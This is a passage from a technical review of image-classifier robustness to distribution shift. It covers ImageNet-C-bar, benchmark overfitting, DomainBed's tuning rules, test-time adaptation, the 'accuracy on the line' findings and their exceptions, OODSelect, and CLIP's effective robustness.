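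If images from a car's camera will have motion blur, it is useful to train on images that look like motion blur. Similarity between training images and test corruptions becomes a problem when readers take a score on 15 corruption types as an estimate of robustness to types that nobody has tested.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that are far from it in feature space. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C, to test this:

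1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from publicly available image filters and noise patterns, at strengths that left the pictures recognizable to people.
2. They sampled 100,000 possible test sets of ten corruptions each, and accepted a set only if an ordinary network's average error on it was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. They measured how far each set's corruptions were from their nearest neighbors in ImageNet-C.
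4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to this distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

The second step matters because harsher corruptions tend to lie farther away, so selecting for distance alone would have produced a harder test. The selected corruptions include a checkerboard of blocked-out squares, concentric waves, sparkles, several unusual noise patterns and the distortion of light through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before seeing any augmentation method's results, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular methods perform badly.

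The first two columns of results are average error rates for ResNet-50s. The last two compare each method with the ordinary network. "Stylized" means style transfer.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
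| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions than on the old ones. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain and AugMix kept about three fifths. DeepAugment with AugMix lost as many points as Patch Gaussian (7.3), but its original gain was much larger and it kept more than half. Methods that alter images in many ways generally kept more of their gains, presumably because some of their alterations resemble a new corruption.

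These losses could mean only that ImageNet-C-bar is harder for any network that does well on ImageNet-C. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that do not owe their robustness mainly to augmentation:

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram images | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 with NoisyStudent | 52.1% | 52.2% |
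| ViT-S | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of the models did better on the new corruptions and none lost much more than a point, so the new set isn't generally harder for strong models. The control is imperfect because NoisyStudent also uses augmentation, and the Instagram pictures may have included some of the test corruptions.

#### How much the ten new types can tell

An average over ten corruptions can still depend on one or two of them. All the augmentation methods did much better than the ordinary network on a pattern called blue noise sample, which resembles impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suspected that their distance measure had failed to detect the similarity. Without this pattern and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian (57.2% error) and AutoAugment (57.3%) barely improve on the ordinary network (57.4%). AugMix still does better, with an error of 54.3%. DeepAugment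 with AugMix averages 49.8% on the remaining eight corruptions, a gain of 7.6 points, but much of that gain comes from a regular wave pattern on which error fell from 79% to 48%.

A method that lowers average error can still raise error on some corruptions. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, which uses small images, Patch Gaussian cut the average error from 27.1% to 23.8%, but it raised error from 42.9% to 59.5% on a corruption that imitates the color fringes of a cheap lens.

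ImageNet-C-bar is better for testing whether gains extend to unfamiliar corruptions than for predicting performance in use. Few cameras produce checkerboards or concentric waves, so the new set is no closer than ImageNet-C to weighting corruptions by how often they occur. A method that fails on sparkles but handles noise and fog may still meet a carmaker's needs. Mintun and colleagues also found that training on one alteration still helps with a family of similar corruptions, and that adding dissimilar alterations to a scheme does little harm, so a broad scheme could cover many corruptions its designers never thought of.

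### Validation and test groups of corruption types

Mintun and colleagues compare training for corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training data and the corruption types are the test data. These datasets are tiny. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, whereas ImageNet has 50,000 clean test images, which were reused for years with little harm. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose splitting the corruption types into a validation group, for use while developing a method, and a dissimilar test group for the final score. Both groups can use the same photographs, because only the corruption types have to be new.

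Mintun and colleagues consider ImageNet-C's four development types too similar to the test types for this purpose. The results for speckle noise, one of the four, support this. Training on it raised accuracy on the three test noises from about 27% to 54%, but raised accuracy on the other 12 types by only 2.2 points. Tuning a method on speckle noise would therefore tune it for the three test noises, which make up a fifth of the benchmark.

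A useful split between tuning and test corruptions has to keep whole families of corruptions together. The six groups proposed by Laugros and colleagues could serve as these families. Across 21 models, accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. Tuning on Gaussian noise and testing on shot noise would therefore reveal little about general robustness, whereas tuning on noise and testing on color distortions would be a much stricter test. Even a split by group becomes less effective with repeated use, because scores on the test group can influence what researchers try next.

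### Tuning on the test domain

Researchers can also fit a benchmark by choosing the training settings that score best on it, even if they don't imitate its images. Rusak and colleagues, for example, trained with different strengths of Gaussian noise, compared the results on ImageNet-C, and used the best strength in their main comparisons.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined this problem in the related field of domain generalization, where a model learns from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then has to classify images from a domain it has not seen, such as sketches. Every method has settings to choose, and there is no obvious way to choose them without data from the test domain. Many papers did not explain how the settings were chosen, so some researchers may have used the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz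 argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

They built DomainBed, a software package that tests every method under the same conditions. Its first version had nine methods, seven datasets and three selection rules:

- Training-domain validation keeps back some images from each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave-one-domain-out trains several models, each without one of the training domains, and picks the settings that do best on the missing domains.
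- Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, picks the settings that do best on images from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings for each method on each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total. The table compares ordinary training, which pools the training domains, with the best of the eight specialized methods. It also gives results for Colored MNIST, a dataset where a digit's color predicts its label in training but not in the test domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to ignore such spurious correlations by finding features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

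| Selection rule | Ordinary, all datasets | Best other method, all datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Under every tuning rule, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ordinary training by 11.7 points when both are tuned on the test domain, but has no advantage when both are tuned on held-out training images. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains would report a gain of 18.2 points, and most of that gain would come from the unequal tuning.

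Colored MNIST is an artificial and extreme case. On the other datasets, changing the rule usually moved scores by a few points or less. A more favorable reading of the IRM result is that the method can find a good solution, but nobody knows how to recognize it without test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow oracle results as a step in research if papers label them clearly and limit access to the test domain. DomainBed allows a method only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each choice of settings.

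Their ordinary networks also beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the networks scored 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. Some earlier papers had therefore compared their methods with weak baselines. The specialized methods may still be useful, since the same improvements might have helped them too.

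### Adapting to unlabelled test images

A model can also adjust itself to the test data after training. Schneider and colleagues did this through batch normalization, whose rescaling normally relies on averages and variances from the training images. These no longer fit when the images are noisy or foggy. They recalculated these statistics on corrupted images, without using any labels. For small batches, they mixed the old and new values:

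adapted average = N/(N + n) × training average + n/(N + n) × test average

Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the training statistics keep. The variance is adapted in the same way. With N = 16 and n = 8, a signal that averages 0 on training images and 3 on foggy ones gets an adapted average of 1.

The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C for four ResNet-50s. The last column gives the mCE after adapting the ordinary network to all 50,000 images and the others to batches of 4,096.

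| Training | No adaptation | 8 images | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Adversarial noise training | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

An ordinary network with adaptation scores better than an unadapted network trained with adversarial noise training. AugMix scores worse than adversarial noise training when neither is adapted, but better when both are. Comparing one method's adapted score with another's unadapted score would therefore be misleading. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting three scores, for no adaptation, adaptation to eight images and adaptation to the full set.

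The adapted score measures something different from the usual score, because every batch in Schneider and colleagues' tests contained a single corruption at a single severity. This is realistic for a factory camera with a dirty lens or a car in a long sandstorm, and they argue that the usual score underestimates how well models could do in such conditions. It is less realistic for a website that receives photographs from thousands of phones. When they shuffled the corruptions and severities together, the benefit of adapting nearly vanished, and error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

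Adaptation was also much less useful on most natural shifts. It gave no improvement on ImageNetV2, left error on ImageNet-A above 99% and lowered error on ObjectNet by about two points. It lowered error from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, whose renditions differ from photographs in a more systematic way. For the largest network trained on Instagram images, adaptation raised mCE slightly, from 45.7 to 47.3.

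Later methods kept updating a network's weights while it was in use, so an early mistake could affect everything after it. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on very long streams of images in which the corruption gradually changes. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. A simple alternative that resets the network to its original state at regular intervals matched or beat the leading methods. A method can therefore have a good average over a short test with one fixed corruption and still fail after enough images.

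### Separating overfitting from a real gain

The simplest check is to break the average down by corruption type and recalculate it without the types closest to the training alterations. This is necessary even when a method does not train on the benchmark's corruptions. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a variant of Patch Gaussian that replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise, which is not in ImageNet-C. Corruption error still fell by 12 points on each of the three noise types, but it did not change on fog and fell by only two points on contrast.

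A new set of dissimilar corruptions is a stronger test only if it is about as difficult for the ordinary network as the old set, and strong models built in other ways don't also lose accuracy on it. The developers must also finalize their settings before they see the results. If they tune the new method on the test corruptions, they should tune the baseline on them too, with the same number of attempts. Any adaptation to test images must also be the same for both.

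Even a gain that carries over to new synthetic corruptions may not carry over to unmodified photographs. DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest error of these methods on ImageNet-C-bar, and its gains on real blur and ImageNet-R are further evidence that overfitting cannot explain all of its improvement. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeepAugment without AugMix on storefronts, it raised error by 3.3 points on familiar countries and by 2.4 points on France. Its low mCE is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a new country.

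## 2021 to 2026: when clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Effective robustness is informative only where ordinary models lie close to a line. Until 2021, most of the evidence for such lines came from ImageNet and rebuilt versions of familiar test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for them in a much wider range of data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to recent neural networks, and scored each on ID and OOD test sets.

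### How strong the relation was

Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Miller and colleagues used three datasets from other tasks. FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images, with OOD images from later years. iWildCam-WILDS contains wildlife images from automatic cameras, with OOD images from cameras in new places. Both belong to WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. In YCB-Objects, models estimate the pose of computer-rendered objects, and the OOD images have different lighting and textures.

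As before, a higher r² means that the models lie closer to a straight line.

| ID data | OOD data | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog from CIFAR-10-C | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness from CIFAR-10-C | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
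| FMoW-WILDS | later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects | new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models pre-trained on ImageNet | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Older theory does not predict this, because it only limits how far a model's ID and OOD accuracy can differ, depending on how different the two distributions are. Two models with equal clean accuracy could therefore have very different shifted accuracy, but in most of these tests their shifted accuracy was similar. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the number of training images, down to 1% of the full set. These changes moved models along the line (r² = 0.99) but not away from it. Miller and colleagues conjectured that on shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, every model with ordinary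 training on the ID data has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the value the line predicts.

The wildlife pictures fit this account less well. For models trained from scratch, the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the pre-trained models follow a different line. Effective robustness on this shift therefore depends on which group's line is used as the baseline.

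### The probit scale and a theory of the line

Miller and colleagues rescaled accuracies with the probit instead of the logit. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z, the probit of an accuracy p is the z for which Φ(z) = p. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2. Both scales made the lines much straighter than plain percentages did, but the probit also follows from a simple theory of why there should be a line.

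Suppose there are two equally common classes and each example is a list of d numbers. Examples of one class scatter around an average μ and those of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and picks a class by the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

clean accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

so the probit of its accuracy is the separation between the classes, as the classifier sees it, measured in standard deviations. Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply σ by γ, and push the averages a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the same formula gives

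probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(clean accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

The last term is the only one that can differ between models of equal clean accuracy. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so this term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a model with 84.1% clean accuracy should score Φ(0.7), or 75.8%, on the shifted data, and a model with 97.7% should score Φ(1.4), or 91.9%.

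The derivation needs two conditions. First, the direction of the shift must be independent of the models, so an attacker who has studied the models cannot choose it, and the pre-training data cannot contain information about the shift. Second, the scatter of the data (its covariance) may grow or shrink only by the same factor in every direction.

An invented example shows what happens when the scatter changes shape. Classifier P uses a feature whose class averages are 2 and −2, with standard deviation 2. Classifier Q uses one with averages 0.5 and −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Both are 84.1% accurate, because both features separate the classes equally well relative to their scatter. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to both features lowers P's accuracy to 81.4% and Q's to 67.3%. Noise proportional to each feature's own scatter would have lowered both accuracies equally.

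Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction gave one of their weakest relations, with an r² of 0.44. When they used noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, r² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters for Gaussian noise. But the theory doesn't explain why fog gives a nearly perfect line, and Miller and colleagues present it only as a starting point.

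The other clear exception was Camelyon17-WILDS, where models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor and the OOD patches come from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

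### From a correlation to advice

Many readers took these results to mean that improving clean accuracy is enough. A large study by Wenzel and others advised practitioners who want robustness that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error" (quoted in Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). Others inferred that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice, since a model that relied on them should gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy.

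Miller and colleagues had been more careful. They wrote that where the line holds, the best model on ID data is also the best on OOD data, but they answered "No" to whether researchers should work only on ID accuracy. The pattern describes existing models, nearly all of them trained to be as accurate as possible on ID data. Adding more models of the same kind can't show whether some other kind would trade one accuracy for the other.

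### Negative relations among more varied models

Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17 with ten DenseNet-121 models that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They retrained only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

They also trained models to differ from one another, in groups of 24 last layers that share the same frozen network. For each last layer, the gradient records which of the network's features would change its answer most. The training objective penalizes pairs whose gradients point the same way:

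loss = classification loss + λ × (sum, over images and pairs, of gradient i · gradient j)

With λ = 10, the 24 classifiers had to use different features, even where this cost them ID accuracy.

Among the ordinary models that shared an original seed, longer training usually raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The diverse models covered a much wider range and showed the pattern clearly. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell, so the models with the best ID accuracy were not the most accurate on the new hospital.

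Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten seeds together, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely scattered OOD accuracy. Selecting models by ID accuracy has the same effect. Spawrious, a benchmark paper on spurious correlations, tuned every method for maximum ID accuracy, obtained 98–99% for all of them and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy, though one would have been hard to detect in such a narrow range.

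The wide range in the Camelyon17 plots comes mostly from classifiers that nobody would normally train, and Teney and colleagues varied only the last layer. But they also found negative relations between clean and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets using only well-known training methods. One of these datasets, Waterbirds, is weak evidence about ordinary shifts, because its designers linked bird type to background in the training images and removed that link in the test images. A dataset of preprint abstracts is better evidence, because its OOD abstracts just come from a different period. The task is to assign each abstract to one of 172 subject categories. Here too they found a trade-off, both across epochs of the same run and across methods.

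They do not know how common such cases are. They suggest informally that small shifts, such as the one to ImageNetV2, leave most useful features intact, so shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy, while larger shifts make more features misleading. More training data from the same source would not help, because a larger sample has the same biases. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identified a different cause of a negative relation between clean and shifted accuracy, the combination of wrong labels with "nuisance" features that are irrelevant to the task.

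Miller's and Teney's results conflict less than the paper titles suggest. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception, and nobody has overturned the near-perfect linear fits on CIFAR-10.2 or ImageNetV2. Teney and colleagues refute only the general advice, because nobody can tell in advance which kind of shift a model will face.

### What a test for spurious correlations requires

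A second objection is that, even if the lines hold, the benchmarks that produce them may not test the right thing. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many of the positive images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing the model on images from a second hospital would not expose the problem if most of the positive images there also contained tubes.

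Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identify when a shift exposes a model's reliance on a spurious feature. The feature's relation to the label must reverse on the OOD data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025; also at ICLR 2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. A benchmark meant to test for such reliance is therefore "misspecified" if it shows accuracy on the line.

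An example with two features shows why. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using one number for the animal's shape and another for its background, each with standard deviation 1. The shape number averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels everywhere. The background number averages +m for cows and −m for camels, with m = 1 in the training data, where cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The classifier adds the shape number to w times the background number, so its accuracy is Φ( (1 + wm) / √(1 + w²) ).

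| Test data | Shape only (w = 0) | Some background (w = 0.5) | Both equally (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, m = 1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Slightly weaker background signal, m = 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Much weaker background signal, m = 0.2 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Reversed background, m = −1 | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

With m = 0.8, the models keep their ID order, and the one that relies most on the background still ranks first. A researcher would see accuracy on the line and might conclude that relying on backgrounds does no harm. With m = 0.2, the order reverses, although cows are still slightly more likely than camels to stand on grass. The model that uses both features equally falls behind the shape-only model once m drops below about 0.41, so the shift has to remove more than half of the background's signal before the ranking shows any harm from relying on the background.

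Colored MNIST, DomainBed's dataset of colored digits, meets the condition by design. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), the methods tested kept high accuracy in the two domains where the correlation between color and label was +90% and +80%, but did badly in the domain where it was −90%. However, Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading OOD datasets they checked. They recommend building new benchmarks around events that naturally break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

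The word "misspecified" applies only to one purpose. ImageNetV2 is a good test of whether accuracy carries over to similar photographs, and a user who expects a shift like m = 0.8 should choose the model that uses the background. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about an earlier study, in which models with access to every feature beat models restricted to causes of the outcome. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, many non-causal features had barely changed between domains, so leaving them out only discarded information. In the paper's simulation, the model with all features did better when the non-causal relation stayed the same and worse when its sign flipped.

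Accuracy on the line is evidence that a shift does not penalize spurious features, but a missing line doesn't prove that the shift penalizes them. Equal-strength Gaussian noise breaks the line on CIFAR-10 by changing the covariance, and a small or badly labelled test set could blur it too, so a benchmark builder still has to show which feature changed.

### OODSelect: looking inside the average

Both objections so far concern whole test sets. A positive line over a whole set can also hide a negative one in part of it. Kaplun and others had already found a group of CIFAR images, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which better classifiers did worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method, OODSelect, that searches for such groups in any dataset:

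1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a subset size S.
4. Search for the S examples on which the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

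There are far too many subsets to try each one. OODSelect therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to minimize

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and most weights end up near 0 or 1.

Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on ID data and get 3, 4 and 5 of seven OOD images right, so OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. The trend may still reverse on two of those images, with the weakest model getting both right, the middle one getting one right and the strongest getting neither. OODSelect with S = 2 would pick those two images.

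The table lists the largest subset on which Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest negative subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
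| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images come from a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the full OOD set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. In Terra Incognita, where the OOD images come from a camera at a new location, the correlation was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images. The excluded images include bobcats in the center of a daylight scene, as in the training data, while the selected ones include partly hidden animals and infrared images.

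In PACS, only a small subset behaves this way. The correlation is 0.81 over all the sketches and about zero on a subset with 60% of them. The method therefore doesn't find large negative subsets everywhere.

### Is the negative correlation built in?

The obvious objection is that OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so finding one proves little. With three models and seven images, as in the example above, chance alone could produce it. Salaudeen and colleagues made several comparisons that bear on this:

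- **Held-out models.** The reported correlations come from models that the search did not use. An accidental pattern in the mistakes of the first group would not carry over.
- **Separate designs.** A held-out ResNet-152 may make the same mistakes as a ResNet-50 from the search. When they kept whole families of designs apart, the negative correlation on the X-rays became weaker but did not go away.
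- **Random subsets.** These kept the strong positive correlation of the full set, so a smaller sample is not the cause.
- **Most-misclassified examples.** On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero. Difficulty alone makes all models fail, whereas OODSelect finds images on which the better models fail more.

Rank correlations, which a few extreme models cannot dominate, gave similar results. A category of conditions of the lung's lining was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, while the share of images without any finding hardly differed (39% and 38%). Models that did better overall did worse on patients with these conditions.

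This is convincing evidence that models with this training consistently show the pattern on these images, but weaker evidence about the cause. The search and the final measurement use different models but the same images, so the result does not show that one could recognize the problem in a new patient's X-ray. Wrong labels could also contribute, because a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and lose credit for a correct answer. The most-misclassified comparison is evidence against label errors scattered evenly over all images, but not against label errors concentrated on certain conditions.

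The size of a subset is also easy to misread, because adding images that every model gets right raises all the scores but leaves the correlation almost unchanged. A negative subset of 55,000 X-rays may therefore contain many such images. The correlation also doesn't measure how many points the better models trail by. Suppose a weaker model scores 72% on the 77% of images in the subset and 40% on the rest, while a stronger one scores 70% on both. The stronger model is more than five points ahead overall and only two behind on the subset.

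Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Ghassemi, one of the paper's co-authors, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The table does not support this as a general rule, because its percentages are for subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and at −0.3 better models do somewhat worse on average, with many exceptions. In the conference version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues make the more defensible claim that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples.

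### Reporting more than the average

A model can have the highest average accuracy on the OOD set and still do badly on a small group of images. Suppose that 95% of the images show cows on grass and 5% show cows on sand. Model F scores 98% on the first group and 40% on the second, for an average of 95.1%. Model G scores 94% and 90%, for an average of 93.8%. F has the higher average, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, is only 40%, compared with 90% for G.

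Reports should therefore give results for each domain and for the worst group alongside the average. Stanford HAI adds that averaging over several datasets can also hide important differences. Miller and colleagues ask for a scatter plot of ID and OOD accuracy for related models, so that readers can see whether the points fall on a line and where a new method lies relative to it. Teney's results suggest plotting models at several training lengths, without first discarding those with lower ID accuracy.

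How informative worst-group accuracy is depends on how the groups are chosen. The OOD score for the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS is already the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst, and it still lies close to a line when plotted against clean accuracy (r² = 0.984). Small groups also give noisy scores. With 100 images and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight points either way, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low.

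Worst-group accuracy does not measure one general ability either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared how training methods scored on several datasets. Worst-group results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. A method that improves worst-group accuracy on one dataset may therefore not improve it on another.

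OODSelect needs no group labels, so it can be used where nobody knows what the groups should be. Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets and want researchers to use them as standalone tests. Those tests would share a weakness with ImageNet-A, whose collectors kept the pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The subsets reflect the mistakes of the models used in the search, and a later model may score well on them by making different mistakes rather than fewer. Models that match images with text, used without any training on the ID data, show positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets of images may be equally new to these models, or equally familiar.

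## 2021 to 2025: models trained on web data

Drawings and blurred pictures are clearly out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but they may not be for a model trained on the web, which is full of both. This became a practical problem in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Its accuracy on shifted test sets was far above the line that ImageNet models follow.

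### How CLIP works and what it scored

CLIP combines an image network with a text network. According to OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, the model was trained to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with a given image. This contrastive training pulls the representations of matching images and texts together and pushes those of other pairs apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP doesn't first have to be trained on the test's own classes.

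*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP removed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6.

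The advantage was much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. One of the smaller CLIP models scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on the drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an ImageNet network on the usual line with 68% clean accuracy would score only about 14% on the drawings. CLIP's effective robustness on this set was therefore at least 28 points, compared with one or two points for the best models on ImageNetV2 before CLIP.

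OpenAI's explanation was that other models "cheat". A network trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that help only on ImageNet, whereas zero-shot CLIP has not been fitted to that dataset. To test this, OpenAI trained a final classification layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve.

The result fits that explanation, but it also shows how much effective robustness depends on clean accuracy. On the invented line used earlier, a model with 76% clean and 70% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of +6.5. If further training raises its clean accuracy to 86% but leaves its shifted accuracy at 70%, its effective robustness falls to −7.1. CLIP's high effective robustness could therefore mean that it was unusually accurate on shifted images, or that its ImageNet accuracy was low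 for such a capable model because it had not learned ImageNet's conventions.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from ImageNet networks in several ways, so Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the wording of the prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. They ruled out the number of images because earlier studies had found that changing it did not move models off the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

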